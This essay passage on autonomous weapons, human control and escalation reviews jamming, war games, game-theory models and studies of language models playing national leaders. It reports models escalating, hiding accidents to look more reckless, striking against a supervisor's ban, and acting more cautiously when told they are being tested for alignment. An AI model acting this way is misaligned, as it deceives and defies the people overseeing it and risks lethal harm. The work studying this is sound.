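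*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to some time-critical defences. Five seconds is enough time to press a button but probably not to check anything, so the rule would mostly help a supervisor who was already suspicious. When time allows, a minimum based on how long a check takes would do more to keep the system cautious.

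### When jamming cuts the link

Jamming can cut off a person supervising a distant drone by radio, but not a ship's crew, who control their guns through cables. Directive 3000.09 lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, but has no separate rule for a weapon that loses its link to its supervisor. A weapon that leaves its set area or runs out of time must stop or request instructions, and without a link it can only stop. Within those limits, it may carry on unsupervised. The exemption from senior review even covers some weapons located away from the base they defend, as long as their design lets an operator intervene.

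When a weapon loses contact with its supervisor, the only supervision left is whatever people put into it beforehand. CNAS says that a radio link could have addressed the worry about long searches by LOCAAS, a cancelled weapon for hunting launchers, but would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack. A link that works on most days can also lead people to accept a wider search or a looser target description than they would otherwise risk. Suppose a drone can fly for two and a half hours, like the Harpy, and its supervisor can normally stop it within 15 seconds. If the enemy jams the link just after launch, the drone could keep making the same mistake for two and a half hours, 600 times as long.

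The safest arrangement is to make permission to fire expire unless the supervisor keeps renewing it with a coded signal. Leys proposes something similar for submarines, with a far longer limit. With a ten-minute limit, a drone flying at 50 metres per second could travel at most 30 kilometres after its last renewal before it had to hold fire. It would also stop firing within ten minutes of any ceasefire agreed while the link was down. However, an enemy who could jam the signal for more than ten minutes could stop every drone in the area from firing, and would have good reason to start jamming just before an attack.

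## What do war games show about accepting losses?

Nobody has published a record of two hostile forces of autonomous weapons meeting in a crisis, so researchers use war games. In a war game, players make decisions for one side of an imagined conflict, and an umpire or a computer works out the results. Unlike sensor trials, games can test whether whoever is in charge will accept a loss when they could hit back.

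### The RAND game

In 2020 the American research institute RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong and colleagues, which drew on a war game involving AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led the conflict to escalate without anyone intending it.

Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. If giving a machine more control shows resolve, a cautious setting may look like weakness, and a commander could abandon it to send a message, even without a battlefield reason. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

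One game can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. Even if one such game in ten led to accidental escalation, a single game would have a 10 per cent chance of producing it. The people who write the rules also decide how fast the machines react, so they may build in part of the result. RAND calls the work exploratory. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises earlier games about AI and escalation as "designed more for gaining perspective than for evaluating strategy".

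A better test would run the same crisis many times and change one thing at a time. That is hard to do with generals and diplomats, but easy with software.

### Language models as national leaders

A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned to produce text from an enormous amount of human writing. In these experiments, researchers tell the model that it leads or advises a country, describe a crisis, and ask it to choose an action.

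The language models in war games are very different from the software that fires a weapon. The Phalanx gun's program, for example, contains nothing about alliances or reputations. A language model would more likely advise a leader or a planning staff. How often it chooses war in a game therefore can't be used to predict how often an autonomous weapon would shoot.

The best-known early result is from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every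 model in these simulations escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the escalation followed no predictable pattern.

Most of the models' actions were peaceful, though. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, although most of the models produced some. These outliers weighed heavily in the scoring, because a nuclear attack raised a country's escalation score by 60 points, while a peace initiative could lower it by only 2.

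### Did any model concede?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against each other in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed country. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time.

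Of the 30 available actions, eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions, and the other 21 increased in severity from diplomatic protests to all-out nuclear war.

No model chose a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9 per cent of the time). *Shall we play a game*, King's College London's plain-language account of the study, says of the models, "When losing, they escalated or died trying." At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

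That summary is a little too strong, because GPT-5.2 often lost without escalating much. It played four games against other models in scenarios with no deadline, mostly held back, and lost all four. In a 40-turn game against a copy of itself, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, although one side was slowly losing territory throughout. GPT-5.2 never offered to give anything up, but it did let an opponent gain ground when it could have escalated. That is closer than surrender to what a weapon on a cautious setting would have to do.

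GPT-5.2 showed restraint only in games without a deadline, much as one would expect from use-or-lose pressure. Four scenarios ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. In these games GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons every time, and it won six of its eight games against other models. However, the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the study cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. In one, for example, the briefing warned that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation.

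The rules also made conceding usually a bad move for a player trying to win. On each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Leaders' briefings included warnings that they would lose their allies or invite new challenges if they backed down. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but no one lost points for dead civilians. In the formula for holding fire, the game had a large *L*, the loss from holding back, and hardly any *X*, the harm from escalation.

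Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make capitulation hard for models to learn, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring is a simpler explanation for at least part of this absence. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to rerun the game with a reward for avoiding war, and preferably with some human players, since Payne's games had none.

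Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat, so language models have few examples to learn from. Panda and Reddie also warn that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

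### Accidents in Payne's games

Payne's games included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the computer would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. In one, GPT-5.2 ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but the computer turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Gemini launched the third attack deliberately.

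A model could tell its opponent that an escalation was unintended, but some models reasoned that staying silent would give them an advantage. Gemini, for example, planned to use an accident to seem more reckless than it was. The swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe would create a similar problem, because each side would see what the other's weapons did but have to guess whether it was intended. Payne chose the accident rate, so the games don't show how often real weapons would malfunction.

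### Later tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models a set of questions about nuclear policy and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed country faced a crisis and the model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose to threaten it 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

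These results conflict with Payne's less than they appear to. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The length of the games could therefore explain about half of the 95 per cent, and the scoring, the deadlines and the presence of an opponent may explain much of the rest. Jensen and colleagues did not repeat Payne's experiment, and their list of answers had no separate option for giving something up.

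The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked one of these models the same question twice could be advised to threaten nuclear war the first time and to show restraint the second.

Small changes to a question can also change a model's answer. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine rounds of a worsening crisis and asked them to choose just the tenth move, varying only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese rather than English.

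*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 versions of the decision varied in chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", it fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

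The extra sentence also changed which factor affected the models most, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths in 12 of the 20. This was mostly because success and public support had less effect, and there was only weak evidence that civilian deaths had more. A ministry that tests an adviser under an obvious label may therefore measure more caution than the adviser will show in use.

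Some of the newer evidence is worrying. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models newer than those Rivera tested and found catastrophic actions in simulations, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden. Better reasoning did not eliminate these actions.

### Two simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about language models is premature, because users can change the models' behavior without any technical training. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries in Rivera's 14-day game, using its neutral starting point. They then tried two kinds of change, running the game ten times for each version.

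They first lowered the *temperature*, a number that controls how random a model's choices are. Suppose a model choosing between "negotiate" and "attack" is nine times as likely to write "negotiate" at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares that ratio to 81 to 1, so the chance of "attack" falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Near zero, the model almost always writes the most likely word.

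They also changed the instructions. In one version, they told the model to write privately, before acting, about how to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others. In another, they told it to write about ways to de-escalate.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
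| Write about objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation had much less effect, cutting the score by 8 per cent. The countries took about six nuclear actions over the ten runs in the original version. With the de-escalation instruction they took none, although the crisis still worsened over the 14 days.

Elbaum and Panter did not measure the disadvantages of this restraint. The game had no way to score whether a country achieved its other aims, so a country that did nothing while its neighbours took what they wanted would have looked like a success. Payne's games suggest that restraint can be a serious disadvantage, since GPT-5.2 lost every game in which it was consistently restrained against another model.

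Lowering a model's temperature is also a doubtful way to make it cautious. It makes unlikely choices rarer, which helps if those are the violent ones. If the model is already more likely to attack than to negotiate, a lower temperature makes it attack more reliably. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

The de-escalation instruction is more promising because it changes what the model considers before acting. But Elbaum and Panter tested it on only one small model, Mistral-7B. They regard this as a hard test because the model has had less safety training than larger ones. It may have been easy in another way, since a model that often makes erratic choices has more room to improve.

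### Choosing the orders for an automated weapon

A language model could help people decide when an autonomous weapon may fire. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested something close to this with both experts and models.

In one war game, small Chinese militia boats manoeuvred dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The ships had a new AI defence system that could fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. The 214 players had backgrounds in national security and worked in 48 teams to recommend firing orders, which ranged from "hold fire at all costs" to letting the system choose its targets and shoot.

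The researchers told some teams that the system judged threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and told others 95 to 99 per cent. Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's level of training made a significant difference to the teams' recommendations. With 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result is worrying for anyone who expects commanders to make a less accurate weapon more cautious.

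In the second part, the system opened fire on the boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Some teams heard that China was calling for calm, and others that it was preparing to take control of the waters around Taiwan. These experienced participants responded differently depending on what they heard about China's intentions, though they had not adjusted earlier to the error rate of their own weapon.

Lamparth and colleagues then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of players. All three chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, so they were not simply more warlike. But they were bad at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to their choices.

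The president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, then to limit damage to the ships, and only then to avoid escalation, had a clearer effect. When the briefing included them, GPT-4 chose "hold fire unless fired upon" in about 24 fewer games out of 100, and GPT-4o in about 10 fewer. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese boats in about 17 more games out of 100.

This lesson also applies to the software that fires a weapon, because its threshold also depends on how people weigh protecting the ship against the risk of escalation. Deadlines may matter in a similar way, if the people setting a threshold believe that waiting means defeat. The percentages from the war games do not apply to this software, and neither does the influence of strategy books, because a missile-defence gun's software is not trained on them.

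CSIS's games, held in 2023, tested whether a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. Only half the groups knew how advanced the rival's AI was, and each player chose three responses to a crisis from a list of 24. Choices did not differ significantly between the two halves, and most players combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures. This is weak evidence against the danger raised by the RAND game, because the sample was small and no machine in the CSIS games started shooting on its own.

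### When only a machine is lost

People are willing to sacrifice machines in battle. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), players fought a ground battle between American and Russian companies with robotic combat vehicles. They sent the robots ahead as armed scouts and often used them as bait. But they gave up the robots to gain an advantage in a war that had already begun, so the game doesn't show whether they would let an enemy destroy a machine to avoid a war.

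In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals play through a crisis in which another country shot down one of their aircraft. The aircraft had a crew in some games and was a drone in others. Groups that lost a drone generally responded with less force. Because the games were otherwise alike, they give better evidence than a single exercise would that restraint is easier when the lost aircraft has no crew. This supports part of Arkin's argument from expendable machines, though the restraint came from the people in charge and not from the aircraft.

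A real case followed the same pattern. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets that night but called off the attack, saying that it might have killed 150 people and was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States instead imposed new sanctions and, according to press reports, carried out a cyberattack.

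Six months later a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and within days American aircraft bombed the Iranian-backed militia that Washington blamed. Much else had changed by then, so the comparison is not controlled, but it fits Lin-Greenberg's results.

The Global Hawk was unarmed, and Trump and his advisers had hours to discuss its loss after it happened. An armed drone under attack would have had only seconds to respond, so its owner would have had to decide beforehand whether it should shoot back or be destroyed. The 2019 case shows that a government can accept the loss of a very expensive machine, which is a good reason to think it *could* set an armed drone not to shoot back, even if the drone would be destroyed.

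Such restraint may also make drones more tempting targets. An Iranian commander said that Iran had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American patrol aircraft, with 35 people on board, that was flying near the Global Hawk. In the RAND game, too, crewed systems seemed better than uncrewed ones at deterring an opponent. If rivals learn that nobody will go to war over a drone, they have less reason to spare the next one, and its owner may start to consider letting it defend itself.

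## Why would rivals choose less cautious settings?

A weapon that holds fire in doubtful cases puts its owner at a greater disadvantage if the other side's weapons do not. On 30 March 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, said that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, and would delegate decisions to them only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he said it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" (*No plans for killer US military robots... yet*, 2016), and would then have to decide how best to compete.

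Altmann and Sauer take Work's remark to mean that the race for speed will inevitably end with machines deciding whom to kill. According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, Work had said only that a rival could force the decision, not what the decision would be, and admitted that the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the issue. He went further in a later interview with the Center for Public Integrity, asking "at what point is the human an impediment?" and answering that people have to delegate because they cannot keep up with war at machine speed.

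### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose a cautious or a quick setting for their weapons before a crisis, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. Each pair gives A's result first.

| | B cautious | B quick |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A quick | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by being quick and 3 by being cautious. If B is quick, A gets 2 by being quick and 1 by being cautious. Being quick is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both choose to be quick and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both were cautious.

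Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects who each gain by accusing the other. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, includes a version about autonomous weapons, in which a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on strike drones. The worst outcome for the minister is to accept the limits while the rival secretly builds swarms, and the best is to build swarms secretly while the rival accepts the limits.

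The dilemma is less severe if the rivalry lasts. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy is mostly software, which others can copy or steal. Suppose B copies A's quick setting after a month. A gains 1 point for that month and loses 1 in every month that follows, so A comes out ahead only if it expects the rivalry to last less than a month after B copies it. That expectation would be odd in peacetime but might be reasonable in a crisis where the first clash could destroy a whole swarm.

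The game also changes if quick weapons shoot down friendly aircraft or start fights nobody wanted. Suppose these accidents reduce the benefit of being quick against a cautious rival from 4 to 2.5.

| | B cautious | B quick |
|---|---|---|
| A cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A quick | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. When both countries make the same choice, neither gains by switching alone. A country that switched would drop from 3 to 2.5 if both had been cautious, and from 2 to 1 if both had been quick. So A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do.

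Let *q* be the probability that B is cautious. On average, A gets

cautious: 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

quick: 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 0.5*q*

Caution is at least as good when 1 + 2*q* ≥ 2 + 0.5*q*. That means 1.5*q* ≥ 1, so *q* must be at least two-thirds.

A loses half a point by being quick against a cautious rival, but a whole point by being cautious against a quick one. Caution therefore makes sense for A only if its rival is at least twice as likely to be cautious as quick.

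A small loss of trust can change the decision. A government that thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to be cautious expects a payoff of 2.6 from caution and 2.4 from speed. If a crisis lowers its estimate to 60 per cent, it expects 2.2 from caution and 2.3 from speed, so it should switch to speed, even though its weapons and aims haven't changed. B can make the same calculation about A.

### How fear lowers the threshold

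The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of mutual suspicion during the Cold War. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether each side's fear of what the other fears could make an attack steadily more likely, even between two rational players. Schelling (1980) gives the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder, who can guess this, may shoot first.

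Schelling found that such fear does not build up among players who calculate coolly and know the risks. Suppose each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent for both, then against a rival who means to hold back, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4. Both therefore hold back, and thinking harder about each other's fears does not change their choice. If either side's chance rises above 50 per cent, both attack immediately, without a gradual build-up of fear.

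The risk of attack rises gradually if each side responds to danger by becoming more likely to attack by mistake. A nervous householder does this unintentionally, but a government can do it on purpose by adjusting a warning system that sometimes mistakes seagulls for bombers and sometimes misses real bombers. If an attack seems more likely, the government requires less evidence before it retaliates, and so accepts more false alarms. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival does the same, which gives the first government a reason to adjust its system again.

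Autonomous weapons could get into the same spiral through their engagement thresholds. Suppose each side's weapons start with a 2 per cent chance of attacking in a tense encounter and fire only when they are 90 per cent sure that the other side is attacking. In each round, each side resets its chance of attacking to the original 2 per cent plus a fraction of the other side's current chance. The fraction is a half for a mild reaction and nine-tenths for a strong one.

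The software still uses an estimate that 2 per cent of encounters involve an attack, so the owners allow for the extra danger by lowering the threshold. The table gives the threshold that would make the weapon fire on the same readings as a 90 per cent threshold would with an up-to-date estimate.

| | Chance of attack (mild) | Threshold (mild) | Chance of attack (strong) | Threshold (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
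| Start | 2% | 90% | 2% | 90% |
| Round 1 | 3% | 86% | 3.8% | 82% |
| Round 2 | 3.5% | 84% | 5.4% | 76% |
| Eventually | 4% | 82% | 20% | 42% |

Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but both sides end up in more danger than when they started. If each side added at least one point for every point the other added, the increases would continue until an attack was certain.

In both Schelling's model and this one, whether the spiral stops depends on the product of the two sides' reactions, so one calm government can stop it even if its rival overreacts. If A adds 1.5 points for each point B adds, and B adds only half a point for each point A adds, the thresholds settle because the product, 0.75, is less than 1.

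Keeping settings secret does not reliably solve this problem. Schelling considered two sides that know how each other's warning systems work but not how they are set. They can still end up at the same dangerous settings, because each can work out what the other has reason to choose. Greater danger does not always lower the threshold, however. If the rival has also become harder to surprise, a mistaken attack on it is more likely to end badly, which is a reason for more care.

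### Speed and shortcuts

The political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks two features of autonomous weapons matter most for deterrence: they may fight faster, and they may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield (GovAI, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*). NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that a country fighting at machine speed can win sooner but also lose sooner. A government that could lose within hours has a good reason to avoid war, but if it thinks war is coming anyway, it also has a reason to shoot first.

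Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, extends this to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear losing a fast conventional war before they have time to think may launch on warning, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch. The temptation is stronger if they doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might therefore be more drawn to automation than countries with more secure forces. The same probably holds for conventional weapons, since a navy that expects most of its ships to survive the first salvo can wait for a second look before firing.

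The type of government may also matter. Robert Work thought autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian regimes because they would concentrate the power to act, and Horowitz notes that autocrats often distrust their own armed forces. But a ruler who fears losing control may be just as unwilling to let a machine start a war.

Paul Scharre thinks people misuse the phrase "arms race" for military AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that the danger comes from the belief that there is a race. Governments that believe they are in one may cut testing short to field a system before a competitor does, even if the competitor is not hurrying. An unsafe system could then cause an accident that leads to escalation.

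Cutting tests is in one respect worse than choosing a quick setting, because a commander who lowers the threshold at least knows that the weapon will fire more readily. If a weapon has skipped half its trials, its commander may believe that it is set to 90 per cent when, in practice, only half the contacts it fires at are hostile.

Scharre also worries about an arms race in speed, in which armed forces have to keep up with their rivals by automating decisions they would rather leave to people. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre recalled Work asking what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make worse but faster decisions. The question is hard because a side that decides badly but quickly will win some fights and cause some disasters, and nobody knows in advance which will matter more.

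### Why commanders might stay cautious

Armed forces have their own reasons to resist pressure for less cautious settings. Horowitz argues that they like to have full control over their weapons, and that leaders do not want to limit their own choices when a conflict might escalate. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers, said that the new B-21 would have a crew and that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Scharre hears similar views from senior American officers. Even Altmann and Sauer accept that armed forces have a reason to keep people involved, because machines might attack their own side too fast for anyone to stop them.

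This is strong evidence about nuclear bombers but much weaker evidence about a gun like the Phalanx, which already has an automatic mode. A military can also want control over a weapon without wanting caution. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had control of the weapon and decided to fire.

A more practical argument is that unreliable weapons lose battles. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," Horowitz writes, and the difficulty of proving AI safe has been a major obstacle to its adoption by the American armed forces. Work made a similar argument. According to Breaking Defense (2017), he saw part of the solution in the Pentagon's slow and much-criticised testing, which is supposed to convince officers that machines will do what they expect "reliably and repeatedly".

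Friendly fire could cancel out the benefit of a quick setting. Suppose an air-defence battery stops 80 per cent of incoming missiles on its cautious setting and 95 per cent on its quick one, but the quick setting also raises the chance of shooting at a friendly aircraft from one flight in 10,000 to one in 250.

| | Extra missiles stopped | Extra friendly aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, 500 friendly flights | 1.5 | 1.95 |
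| 100 missiles, 50 friendly flights | 15 | 0.2 |

In the first case, which is closer to Iraq in 2003, the quick setting does more harm than good if losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through. In the second case, most commanders would choose the quick setting, probably rightly. So the owner of the same weapon could face a stag hunt in one campaign and a prisoner's dilemma in another.

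The argument works best for mistakes that hurt the commander's own side. If an army shoots down its own side's jets, its air force will soon complain. If it shoots down a neutral airliner or fires on a passing patrol, much of the harm falls on other people, and an officer judged on how many incoming missiles get through may give that harm too little weight.

It also assumes that commanders know how reliable their weapons are. Horowitz thinks that people tend to overrate a new technology at first, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and only later learn what it can do. Distrust can last a long time. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loaders and repeaters that were already mature, and research suggests that their army fought worse as a result. These generals kept the weapons they knew even in the middle of a war, which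 is some reassurance that competition would not end caution quickly.

Horowitz sees the greatest risk in a period of overconfidence, when enthusiasm leads militaries to put a system into service before engineers have solved its safety problems. On this view, slow or fast progress could be safer than moderate progress, because slow progress would deter commanders from using the system and fast progress might fix its faults in time. Testing can reveal some of those faults, but Work conceded in 2017 that nobody had yet networked enough AI systems to see how they would interact, even on the same side.

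The other reply is that a quick setting may gain nothing where the pace of fighting depends on how fast the weapons move. Scharre thinks an exchange of missiles could still take hours and a ground invasion days. In such cases, reacting faster gains little even against a cautious rival, and a modest risk of accidents makes a quick setting a bad choice.

### Which game is it?

Cobben and colleagues had a language model match risks from a large database to six standard games. Risks that involved several parties fitted three of the games on average, so a rivalry that fits the prisoner's dilemma may fit other games too. They associate races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The choice of a weapon's settings could be described as either.

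The next table shows how A's decision changes with the facts. Two cautious countries always get 3 each.

| What is true | A quick, B cautious | A cautious, B quick | Both quick | A should be cautious if B is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed wins (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 | 2 | Never |
| Accidents cancel the advantage (stag hunt) | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | At least 67% likely to be cautious |
| Accidents barely cancel it | 2.9 | 1 | 2 | At least 91% likely to be cautious |
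| Accidents matter and waiting costs little | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2 | At least 17% likely to be cautious |
| Accidents also spoil a fight between two quick sides | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Cautious or quick |
| Speed wins unless both are quick | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | At most 33% likely to be cautious |

Altmann and Sauer disagree with Leys about an important fact, how much of a force survives the first hit. If almost nothing survives, the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation fairly well, but if most of the force survives, a side loses little by waiting. Commanders can help more drones survive by spreading them out or keeping them further from the rival's, so they can partly choose whether they face a prisoner's dilemma.

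Another is how often quick weapons attack the wrong thing, and when. The stag hunt above gives a result of 2 when both sides are quick, as though accidents did no extra harm in that case. If accidents took the same 1.5 points off that result too, it would fall to 0.5, and A should be cautious whatever B did. Scharre thinks nuclear launch is like this, and that another country automating its launch decisions would not make it a good idea for the United States to do the same.

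The last row is what game theorists call chicken, after drivers who race towards each other to see who will swerve. Each side wants a quick setting only if the other backs down, so each has a reason to commit to one early and publicly. The players in RAND's war game who changed their machines' autonomy to show resolve did something similar.

How much safety a weapon must give up to perform better also matters, as does who is ahead. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines both as possible influences on how much risk governments take. If a better sensor makes a weapon both faster and more accurate, a government doesn't have to trade safety for speed. But if the only way to decide faster is to skip a check, a country that believes it is behind may be more willing to skip it.

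A navy can fly its own aircraft past its own guns in an exercise, count the mistakes, and time how long a second look takes. It cannot measure how much of its swarm would survive a real enemy's first strike, or how cautious that enemy will be. Whether rivals could check each other's settings is a separate problem.

In the meantime, governments act on what they believe and what they hear. In an order to bring AI into a range of military systems, quoted by Lawfare, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The order is about military AI in general and sets no engagement thresholds, but Hegseth assumes something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the slower side loses. If the real game is a stag hunt, the statement itself makes rivals less likely to choose caution. A rival that had thought the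 United States 75 per cent likely to choose cautious settings, and now thinks it 60 per cent likely, has good reason to switch from cautious settings to quick ones.

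## Have armed forces chosen less cautious settings?

No armed force publishes the engagement thresholds of its weapons, so outsiders cannot see whether one has been lowered. They can sometimes learn which decisions commanders have handed to a machine, and why. The reason matters because the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both include only one cause, a rival whose weapons are less cautious. An army may also leave people out of decisions because the enemy jams its radios, it is short of operators, or it has run out of targets. An agreement between rivals on cautious settings could remove the pressure from a rival but leave the other three causes in place.

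### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

In Ukraine, a pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera. A jammer overwhelms the radio signal with noise and works best near the target it protects, where the pilot most needs the video. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the usual remedy, in which the pilot picks an object on the screen and software follows it and steers the drone into it, even if the signal disappears. Russia began using machine vision in its Lancet-3 drones in 2023, and Ukraine developed its own version in response to Russian jamming. These drones could not tell one target from another by themselves, so a person still had to choose the target.

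How much this reduces caution depends on how long the drone flies without a pilot. At 30 metres per second, a jammer with a range of 300 metres cuts the pilot off for the last ten seconds, after someone has looked at the target and chosen it. If a child runs into view during those ten seconds, the pilot can't call off the attack, but the period is short. If jamming covers the last 20 kilometres, the drone flies without a pilot for 11 minutes. The target isn't yet in the camera's view when the link is lost, so nobody can mark it, and the drone must either fly to fixed coordinates or find the target itself.

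Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range weapons, makes a similar argument about moving targets far behind the front. To hit them, an army needs a satellite network like Starlink, a chain of radio relays, or a weapon that can search an area alone. The investigators think Russia is deliberately working towards weapons that can search alone. A computer the size of a credit card is enough to follow a target that an operator has chosen, and a somewhat more expensive civilian module can find and classify targets. Removing the operator's confirmation takes no further hardware or software, so on this account the confirmation step is already a setting.

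Some Ukrainian drones offer the same choice. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the Khartiia brigade uses Bumblebee drones, made by a company belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Their software can pick out a particular target from a stored library, lock on and attack, with or without a pilot.

An army under heavy jamming can avoid that option and keep a person in control by giving up some range. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which no radio jammer can block. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but the pilot sees the target until impact.

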